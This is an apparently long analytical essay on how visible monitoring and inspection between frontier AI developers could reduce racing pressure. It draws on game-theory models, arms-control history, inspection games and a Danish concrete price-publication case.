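# Visible monitoring as a way to build confidence between AI developers

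## Racing pressure and what visible monitoring is

Visible monitoring is observation that the observed party knows about and outsiders can see, such as official inspections, openly acknowledged satellites and published test results. States have long used it to calm military rivalries. Researchers and company leaders now propose it for the rivalry between frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Many people who work for these developers think competition creates racing pressure, an incentive to move faster or with less care than the developers would choose if they knew the others would hold back.

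On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that acceleration. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of progress so that safety work can keep up, and it need not mean a halt. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier*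 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined the term more narrowly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level.

Others soon put the point more strongly than the statement had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) claimed that no single lab is in a position to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment beside his signature, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The difference between being unable and being unwilling matters a good deal for monitoring. If a developer refuses to slow down because it doubts the others, it might change its mind if the doubt went away.

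The signatories also represent one side of the race. A plain-text copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, all but 18 of whom worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had said that development needs to slow, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published a plan for slowing it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments were less supportive. President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

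### Two kinds of race

We can use game theory to ask whether better information would help. In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or race. Each cell below gives illustrative payoffs for A and then B, where higher is better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
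| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whichever B chooses. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by pacing. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. Its table differs only in that each side gets more when both pace than when it races and the other paces, so A's best option is to make the same choice as B.

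Suppose A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*. In the stag hunt, pacing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so A should pace if *p* is above one half. An inspector's report that raises A's estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 changes A's decision without any fine or treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so A would still do better by racing even if inspectors in each of B's data centres proved that B was pacing.

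Even in the stag hunt, the evidence has to be good if misplaced trust does a lot of harm. If the payoff for pacing alone is −5 instead of 1, A needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that B will pace before pacing makes sense. B faces the same calculation about A, so private knowledge isn't enough, and it also matters what each believes about the other's beliefs. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, made this point in a signatory comment that akrolsmir copied, saying that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the US and at the various labs all see that the others also want to slow down.

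Information can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if the rivals interact repeatedly and each would respond to a breach by racing, because early detection then shrinks the head start a cheater can gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms cannot sustain pacing when this risk is low, but when it is high they can, however slowly they learn of each other's progress. At intermediate risk, racing is stable, and pacing is also stable but only if each firm sees the other's internal progress soon enough.

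In the middle case, a small difference in payoff can determine whether a firm is willing to slow down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, if the leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. That is about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, and the loss is enough to rule out slowing first.

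### Which race is it?

Writers on AI disagree about which game best describes AI competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security depends on its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security by definition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That split is plausible because a safety test that takes a few weeks gives a rival much less to exploit than a halted training run does.

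*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states value winning more than they fear losing control of the technology, the only stable outcome is a race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are evenly matched. As their fear of losing control grows, the model can shift to a "Trust" world, in which both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race and each hesitates to pause only because it fears the other will not. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause possible in more cases.

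In a less hopeful case, which game theorists call deadlock, both sides would rather race together than slow down together. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, because each player gets 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Over the whole race, however, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher expected payoff once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 per cent. Evidence about how dangerous the technology is can thus change whether rivals are in deadlock, whereas evidence about a rival's conduct only helps them act on the preferences they already have.

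Monitoring helps little in a deadlock, since neither side wants the restraint it would confirm. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes Trump as wanting AI left "exactly where it is", and a government that really wants that may be in a deadlock. The companies' calls for a joint slowdown look more like a stag hunt, but they are weak evidence for one. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same calls, because it also prefers joint restraint to a joint race, even though it gains most if its rivals slow down while it does not.

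### How visible monitoring differs from its neighbours

Covert intelligence can give A the same facts as an inspection, but B does not know that A has them. If B has slowed down, it therefore cannot count on A being reassured. A also cannot show the evidence to anyone else without putting the source at risk. Monitoring is visible when everyone knows it is in use, even if the party being watched has not consented. It can include satellites and other tools with which one state watches another from outside, known in arms control as national technical means.

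Ordinary regulation informs a government rather than rival developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three proposals in Congress would have a new Commerce Department regulator evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Such rules may well make American models safer, but if the findings stay within the US government, a developer in Beijing learns little about whether it can safely slow down. The same audit could reassure a rival that could see it took place and had some reason to trust the result.

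Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a stated commitment. Visible monitoring can start before anyone has made a commitment. Unlike visible monitoring, verification may also draw on secret sources. The two overlap when inspectors openly check compliance with a treaty.

Visible monitoring is a type of confidence-building measure. Such measures are often voluntary, and they lower mistrust by making conduct easier to see or predict, without themselves limiting capabilities. The idea became prominent during the Cold War, and Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied it to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought fears of an "AI arms race" were overblown, but they worried about accidental war, including the danger that militaries would skimp on testing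 for fear that others would deploy first. Their proposals included rules of the road for autonomous vehicles, markings to show how autonomous a system is, and public commitments to thorough testing. Their general list of measures also included inspections and observers, but they set arms control aside as a separate subject.

Two years later, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) recorded its suggestions in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. These ranged from crisis hotlines and shared incident reports to joint exercises in which rivals probe models for flaws. They observed that states seldom limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that adversaries will do the same. They also warned that software spreads easily and evades monitoring, which is why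 governments had concentrated on hardware. Neither group was trying to slow frontier AI development. The proposals of 2026 use similar tools for a harder purpose, because participants who slow their training might lose their lead, while those who use a hotline give up almost nothing.

### Describing an arrangement

Four questions are enough to describe most monitoring arrangements:

1. Who watches? It may be a rival, a neutral body, a government, or the developer itself.
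2. What do they see? They may get a finished model, or the training runs and safety records behind it.
3. Who learns the result? A report to the company's board reassures different people from one that its competitors can read.
4. What follows from a bad finding? Possible answers include embarrassment, a fine, and a rival's return to racing.

A system card is a document in which a company sets out a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. The company monitors itself and chooses what to disclose, anyone may read the card, and a bad result carries no fixed penalty. Shoker and colleagues saw self-monitoring as the weak point, because outsiders have trouble checking the claims and an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. Credible arrangements for who monitors, what is disclosed and who can see it might be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt,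 but in a prisoner's dilemma cooperation depends mostly on the penalty.

A developer can make its capability, conduct and intentions visible. Capability is what its models can do, along with the computing power behind them. Conduct covers which systems it trains, how fast, and with what security and safety testing. Intentions are what it would do if it had the chance to pull ahead. Watchers can measure capability and observe conduct, but they have to infer intentions, mostly from conduct that a developer bent on winning would have to sacrifice a lot to imitate.

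A developer can often reveal one of these without the others. From a benchmark score, a rival may learn a great deal about capability but nothing about whether the developer would stop if its safety tests went badly. Records of those tests might reveal a great deal about that and nothing about capability. Shoker and colleagues thought this separation useful because safety research is distinct enough from performance research that companies can share their safety work and still guard the rest. The separation is imperfect, because a test for a dangerous ability also measures the ability.

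Visibility could lower racing pressure by showing a developer's intentions. If a developer accepts inspection despite the burden, its rivals have a reason to believe that it prefers mutual restraint to a lead. Visibility could also support an agreement to slow down, because a developer that expects to be caught early has less to gain from cheating. But inspectors who confirm that a developer is holding back may also learn secrets that help its competitors. A developer that sees a rival's progress clearly may find the rival closer than it had assumed, and speed up. Developers who expect scrutiny may also move their work to where it can't be monitored. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised this danger in a comment that akrolsmir copied, warning that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

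## How opening up to inspection signals intentions

A developer that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals can't prove it by saying so. Scholars of international relations call the solution reassurance, which means acting in ways that convince a rival that one prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage. They have mostly studied it between armed states in a security dilemma. In such a dilemma, a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all of them end up in an arms race that none wanted.

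Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, two leading writers on the security dilemma, thought states could ease it by taking steps that an aggressor would be reluctant to take, such as cutting military spending or buying mainly defensive weapons. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) contrasts their view with that of the "offensive realists", who doubt that such signals exist. The realists argue that when states are frightened, a conciliatory step is too dangerous even for a peaceful state, and that when they feel safe, the step carries so little risk that an aggressor will take it too.

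Andrew Kydd modeled this dispute mathematically. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

### What a signal has to cost

Suppose an outcome is worth 4 to developer A if both A and its rival B hold back, 3 if only B holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only A holds back. These stag-hunt preferences make A trustworthy in Kydd's sense, because A would rather return B's cooperation than exploit it. A doesn't know whether B is also trustworthy or is a deceiver that will race whatever A does.

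Let *t* be A's trust, the probability it gives to B being trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*t* to A, and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + *t*. A should hold back only if *t* is at least two-thirds. If *t* is 0.6, A races, even though B may be just like A and racing for the same reason.

Now let B invite inspectors. If B is trustworthy and A believes it, the two move from mutual racing to mutual restraint, and B gains 2. A deceiver would gain more from A's belief, because it would race while A held back. Say it values that outcome at 5, a gain of 3 over mutual racing. The inspection separates the two types if it costs a trustworthy B less than 2 and a deceiver more than 3. Only a trustworthy B would then accept, so A could take acceptance as proof. (B needs the same evidence about A, so in practice both would have to open up.)

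A fee that is the same for everyone can't distinguish honest developers from deceivers. Both would pay a fee of 1, only the deceiver would pay 2.5, and neither would pay 4. Expense alone therefore doesn't make an audit a good signal. The audit has to be worse for a deceiver than for an honest developer, and the main reason it might be is the risk of exposure.

Suppose a developer gains 3 from hosting inspectors, at a cost of 1 in staff time and disruption. If the developer is hiding something, the inspectors find it with probability *q*. The developer then loses the gain of 3 and suffers a further penalty *P*, such as lost customers or prosecution. Its expected cost is therefore 1 + *q*(3 + *P*), which exceeds the gain when *q* is greater than 2/(3 + *P*). Without a further penalty, hosting is a bad bet for a deceiver only if the inspectors have a better than two-thirds chance of finding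 the secret. If *P* is 3, a better than one-third chance is enough.

Harsh penalties do not fully make up for poor inspectors, because inspectors can wrongly condemn a trustworthy B. If they do so with probability *f*, B's expected loss from inspection is 1 + *f*(2 + *P*). B will therefore refuse inspection if *f* is above one-fifth when the penalty *P* is 3, or above one-tenth when *P* is 8.

The signal also depends on B having a choice. If a government orders every developer to admit inspectors, both types will comply, so their compliance reveals nothing about what they want, though the inspectors may still catch violations.

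### Starting small

Rivals can also learn about each other without inspectors, by cooperating on something minor first. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) analysed a two-round game in which the first round can have lower stakes than the second. Trustworthy players and deceivers lose equally if the other player exploits them, but only deceivers give up a gain by not exploiting the other. A trustworthy player will therefore accept somewhat bigger risks to cooperate, and there is always a size of first step that it will take and a deceiver won't. Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

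The payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used show how hard it may be to find the right step. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. If trust, *t*, is below one half, one can work out that the first round separates benign from hostile players when its stakes are between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times those of the second. Below that range, a hostile player cooperates at first so that it can exploit the other in the second round, when more is at stake. Above it, a benign player finds cooperation too risky.

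With trust at one-third, the first round can have anything from two-thirds to twice the stakes of the second. With trust at one-tenth, it can have only a fifth to a quarter of the second round's stakes. If the stakes of a pause in AI training were proportional to its length, two developers with this little trust who hoped eventually to pause for a year would have to start with a pause of roughly 10 to 13 weeks. Kydd is right that a suitable step always exists, but the range is narrow for very mistrustful rivals, and real rivals would have to find it without knowing each other's payoffs.

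Yoder and Haynes paid 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play the game. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign. As Kydd's theory predicts, cooperation was better evidence of good intentions when it was riskier. Benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, but nearly 85 per cent when they were double. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes.

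They still did much worse than the theory predicts. At the best level of stakes, just over 40 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the figure peaked at 54 per cent. Excessive pessimism was part of the problem. Benign players defected in 43.4 per cent of the choices where they should have cooperated first, given how others actually behaved. Students playing for a dollar may be poor stand-ins for company heads or presidents, and Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers might behave more rationally. But the students had simple rules and known odds, which AI developers don't have.

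### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of this approach in 1962. In his strategy, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side makes a small concession without waiting for negotiations. Under his rules, as quoted in the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the initiator announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other side to respond in kind. It takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates, but it keeps making gestures for a considerable time even without an immediate reply. The steps should also vary, covering science and trade as well as weapons. According to the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, Osgood had expanded the list to ten criteria by 1980, with much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defected.

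President Kennedy's initiatives of 1963 are a favourite example. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. By the autumn the exchange had begun to stall, as West Germany objected and an American election approached. Clinton St. Quarterly noted that neither side had given up anything that limited its future options. By Kydd's logic, then, the gestures can't have revealed much about intentions. It's unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood credits him with using GRIT and found a copy of Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

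Laboratory evidence is more favourable. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intent, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent against exploitation. It drew more cooperation than opponents that made deceitful announcements, silently played tit-for-tat, or cooperated half the time. Its advantage disappeared late in the last ten rounds, when all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it. Announcing cooperative steps may therefore bring cooperation sooner, but consistent cooperation without announcements can eventually bring as much. The experiment can't show how much of the early advantage came from the announcements, because the silent tit-for-tat opponent also chose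 its moves differently.

GRIT also can't make a party want restraint. Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used American and Soviet talks to test GRIT and tit-for-tat. The two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, but declassified documents suggest that the United States didn't want one. Even a partner that reciprocates every small step may be waiting to cheat until it can gain more. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood cites, objects that GRIT has no mechanism to keep the parties honest as the stakes rise and cheating becomes more tempting.

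### What makes an opening credible

In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told his negotiators at a security conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections, despite strong opposition from the General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB. The chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the lead negotiator of treason. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that Gorbachev could take this risk only because he had begun to trust Ronald Reagan, so inspection required some trust as well as adding to it. Other scholars think the weak Soviet economy left him no choice. Wheeler and colleagues reply that his main competitors for the leadership would probably have been more confrontational. The dispute matters for AI because an offer to slow down is less convincing from a developer that has run short of money or chips.

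Political trouble at home is one risk that an insincere leader might avoid. For a company, the useful risks are those that fall mainly on a deceiver, and they depend heavily on who chooses what the inspectors see. Suppose a deceiver runs a forbidden training project in one of its ten data centres. If the deceiver picks the site for the visit, the inspectors will never find the project. If the inspectors pick one site at random, they have a one-in-ten chance. In the example above with *P* at 3, they need a chance better than one in three, so they would have to visit four sites, even assuming they recognise the project when they see it. The same goes for the choice of models to test, records to read and employees to interview.

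Inspection access is also weak evidence of good intentions if the developer can withdraw it at will, because a deceiver could show inspectors the harmless sites and cancel before they reached the others. Standing access under a contract is harder to withdraw, and a developer cannot take back published findings that rivals have read. Markets may add to the cost of breaking a promise. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders can reveal their true preferences just by saying that they intend to cooperate, provided that firms under intense competition make sufficiently costly changes because they expect that cooperation. Something similar might happen if investors and chip suppliers changed their plans in response to an announced pause.

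Inspection tests a developer's intentions most when inspectors find something bad. A developer that lets them publish it and invites them back accepts harm that a deceptive developer with worse to hide would be reluctant to risk. If the developer instead ends their access, its earlier clean reports also become less convincing, because rivals will suspect that it tolerated inspection only while the findings were good.

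Rivals should also see the same findings. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model rivals who sometimes misread each other's actions. They conclude that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, whereas private ones lead to conflict traps. A flawed report may therefore do less damage if both developers can read it than if only one has seen it.

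### Signalling benign AI development

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practices "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". They wanted developers to replace broad ethical principles with claims that outsiders could test against evidence, and expected this to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

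Miles Brundage developed the argument in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the 2024 American election. Brundage wants outsiders to have high confidence in four things: that a developer will not cause catastrophic harm by accident, by helping others to cause it, or by letting its technology be stolen; that its statements about risks are complete and accurate; that its statements about how people use its systems are too; and that it has no current plan to harm others, with visible warning if that were to change. Without such evidence, Brundage argues, developers will skimp on safety for fear that others will take advantage of them, while "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so". That reasoning holds only if developers are in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating as long as the others do.

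Brundage's definition of "benign" also leaves out economic competition. A developer could meet all four conditions and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed, so proving that it was benign would relieve only part of the pressure to race. Rivals deciding whether to slow down also need to know whether the developer would slow down with them. Records showing that it had delayed a profitable model after a bad safety test would be better evidence of that than a clean audit of a finished product.

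Some of Brundage's proposals would raise the chance of catching a deceiver. Tracking large stocks of AI chips would make secret projects harder to hide, and he thinks that without it, rivals will suspect a large organisation however benign its known projects look. Rewards for whistleblowers would help because employees may know about models that inspectors never see. Other proposals would reduce what an honest developer risks by opening up. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence. Rivals could also exchange information in stages, each step depending on the last, much as Osgood suggested. They might share safety records first and more revealing data, such as the loss curves that track a model's training, later.

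Brundage also suggests that regulators require certain disclosures, so that no company has to take the commercial risk of disclosing first. This might reveal more about what developers are doing, but a company that discloses because the law requires it has not shown that it would do so willingly. A developer could still signal its intentions by offering more access than is required.

### Staged visits, changed minds and unequal costs

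Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. Brundage mentions the scandal as a warning and worries that an AI lab could similarly choose which model to show auditors. If a deceiver can stage the whole visit, it runs no risk of exposure and inspection burdens it no more than it burdens an honest developer, so it will also agree to be inspected. Rivals who take its agreement as proof of good intentions would then be worse off than if nobody had visited. Letting inspectors choose the model helps only if they know which models exist, so chip records and employees' reports matter even when the visit is thorough.

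The evidence from a genuine visit can also go out of date. Suppose an inspection raises A's trust in B to 0.9, but each month there is a 5 per cent chance that a trustworthy B decides to race, perhaps because it gets a new chief executive or makes a breakthrough. After six months without fresh evidence, A's trust falls below the two-thirds it needs. Brundage asks for visible signs of a change "far enough in advance for appropriate actions to be taken", which suggests continuing access rather than occasional visits. Continuing access is more burdensome, and Brundage concedes that a decisive signal may require a developer to give up more flexibility than it can accept.

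Unequal positions in the race are harder to account for. A leader with valuable methods to protect might count inspection as a loss of 2.5 instead of 1. Since A's belief is worth only 2 to it, it would refuse even if it were trustworthy. Its rivals therefore can't safely treat the refusal as a sign of bad faith. Even a small loss may deter a leader, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

A laggard has fewer secrets worth stealing and more to gain if the leader slows down, so it risks less by offering full access, and its offer is less convincing. The same inspection would therefore reveal different amounts about each developer's intentions. The leader might need a narrower inspection by a neutral auditor to take part without exposing too many secrets. A laggard would have to make a larger sacrifice, such as delaying the model it hoped would close the gap.

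## How monitoring keeps an agreement to slow down

Developers that trust each other enough to agree on a slowdown may be tempted to break it later. Monitoring can preserve the agreement if it exposes cheating before the cheater benefits.

Suppose a pact to slow down is worth 2 a month to each of two developers. A developer that secretly trains faster than the pact allows gets 6 a month until its rival finds out, after which both race and get 0. Each developer values a payoff next month at 95 per cent of the same payoff this month. Keeping the pact for good is worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. Cheating for *k* months is worth 6(1 − 0.95ᵏ)/(1 − 0.95), or about 36 for seven months and 40.4 for eight. The pact therefore holds if each developer expects its rival to catch it within about seven months.

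The inspectors can't use all of that time, because the rival also needs time to accept their evidence and restart its own training. If inspectors visit every six months and the two sides then argue about the findings for two months, a developer that starts cheating just after a visit benefits from it for eight months, and the pact fails.

The deadline is also sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
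|---|---|
| No change | 7 months |
| The cheater keeps an advantage worth 1 a month after exposure | 4 months |
| Next month counts for 90 per cent of this one | 3 months |
| Cheating yields 12 a month | 3 months |
| The cheater keeps an advantage worth 2 a month after exposure | None |

A developer might care less about the future because it is running out of money, or because it expects someone to win the race soon. The last row is the most worrying, because a developer with much better models may go on selling them after its rival discovers the cheating, or use them to stay ahead. If that lead is worth as much as the pact was, the developer benefits from cheating even when inspectors discover it within a month, and only a further penalty can prevent it.

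### Faster progress leaves less time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully on half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The article *METR Time Horizons* gave METR's older estimate as seven months and expected the faster pace to ease in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

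A developer that cheated undetected for seven months could double its models' time horizon at the older rate and nearly quadruple it at the newer one. If an agreement can survive a lead of at most one doubling, monitors now have 3.6 months to catch a cheater instead of seven. This may overstate the problem, because METR measured public models whose developers were working at full speed, and a cheater that has to hide its chips would probably move more slowly.

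METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. If a cheater's monthly gain in the worked example rose in proportion, the seven-month deadline would shrink to three months, or to between two and five months across METR's range.

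Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overstate what AI does in real research. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, they imply task horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The speed of improvement matters more here than the level, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A cheater's lead might therefore grow more slowly too. Even so, an annual inspection would miss the deadline in the original example, which assumes no acceleration.

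### Announced odds and secret dates

Inspectors can't watch everything, and a cheater will look for the gaps. Mathematicians have analysed this contest as an inspection game since the 1960s. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that could be secret nuclear tests, and must decide which ones to check.

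A small example shows why an inspector can benefit from being open about its plan. The inspector can make one visit in two months. The developer can break the agreement once, and it will know whether the inspector came in the first month. The developer gains 1 from a violation the inspector misses, loses 1 from a violation the inspector catches, and gets 0 if it complies. The inspector loses 1 if it misses a violation and 0.5 if it catches one, since even then the agreement has failed.

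If the inspector announces nothing, the formulas in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) imply that the inspector visits in the first month with probability one-third and the developer cheats in that month with probability two-thirds. The inspector loses two-thirds on average. Steady compliance in the first month is impossible, because an inspector who expected it would save the visit for the second month, and the developer could then cheat safely in the first.

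Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to visiting in the first month with a probability just above one-third. The developer does slightly better by complying that month, and cheats in the second only if the inspector has already used the visit. The inspector's average loss falls to about one-third, without any extra visits.

The formal case for making monitoring visible is that inspection can't deter a developer that doesn't know the odds, though secret inspectors may catch just as many violations. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) showed that the inspector has an advantage in going first. It can announce its odds, whereas the other side has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also treats this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection.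 To make the commitment believable, von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel" or similar device with odds that others can verify. The inspector then can't quietly skip a visit that the device selects.

Inspection dates should stay secret even though the odds of an inspection are public. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a year with one interim visit and a thorough inspection at the end. If the interim visit always finds a violation already under way, and is known to come at mid-year, a cheater can go undetected for six months. His formulas imply that a well-chosen random date cuts the average time undetected to about 4.4 months, however the cheater times its start. That result requires the cheater to fix its start date in advance, as it might have to for a large training run. If it can wait for the visit and start the next day, the inspector's best date is mid-year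 again. Avenhaus suspects a similar problem on Munich's trains, where habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check tickets.

A fixed number of visits has the same weakness. In von Stengel's model, the developer complies as long as the inspector has visits left and cheats once they run out. He suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency, with a public random draw. In the worked example about the pact, cheating isn't worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 10.5 per cent chance of finding it each month. If each visit has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, inspectors need to visit in slightly more than one month in five, on dates that nobody can predict, so that the month after a visit is no safer for cheating than any other.

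### False alarms and penalties

False accusations also weaken a pact, and they can make honest developers reluctant to accept inspection. A jump in a data centre's power use might come from a forbidden training run or from a rush of customers. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that a false accusation ends the pact for good, keeping the pact is worth about 29 instead of 40, and the rivals have to catch real cheating within five months instead of seven. A more sensitive test may find cheating sooner, but if it also produces more false accusations, the pact becomes less valuable and cheating more tempting.

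Avenhaus also models this choice. If the inspector were certain that the other side complied, it would prefer not to inspect, because any alarm would be false. As with visits, it does better by publicly committing to how sensitive its test will be. It should choose the lowest rate of false alarms at which the other side is still better off complying than violating.

The penalty for cheating can be a temporary suspension of the agreement, during which both developers race for a fixed period before returning to it. If inspectors find cheating after three months, one can calculate that an eight-month suspension is enough to make it unprofitable. If they take seven months, the suspension has to last 39 months. Faster detection therefore allows milder penalties, which also do less damage when an accusation is wrong.

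Someone still has to impose the penalty. A developer that has dismissed staff or rented out its chips may be unable to resume racing quickly, and a government may hesitate to accuse an ally. It would help if the parties agreed in advance which findings call for an explanation, which allow inspectors to return immediately, and which release the rival from its promise. Otherwise they would have to negotiate the response while the cheater's lead grew.

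### The price of Danish concrete

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that keep prices high. Each company profits when its competitors don't undercut it, but it can profit more by secretly offering discounts. If competitors can see the discounts, they can respond quickly, which makes undercutting less attractive.

Denmark's competition authority accidentally tested whether competitors hold back more when they can see what the others are doing. Makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect actual invoice prices and publish them company by company, hoping that builders would shop around. It published prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions, usually after a three-month lag. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted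 Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year of the first publication, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. Prices at competing firms also moved closer together. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

Construction was recovering at the time, but Albaek and colleagues doubted that this explained much of the price increase. Concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when the industry produced over 50 per cent more, it had used only about 41 per cent of its capacity. Wages and energy prices had barely changed, and cement had become cheaper. The average price of all concrete, including the grades that the authority didn't publish, rose much less than the published prices.

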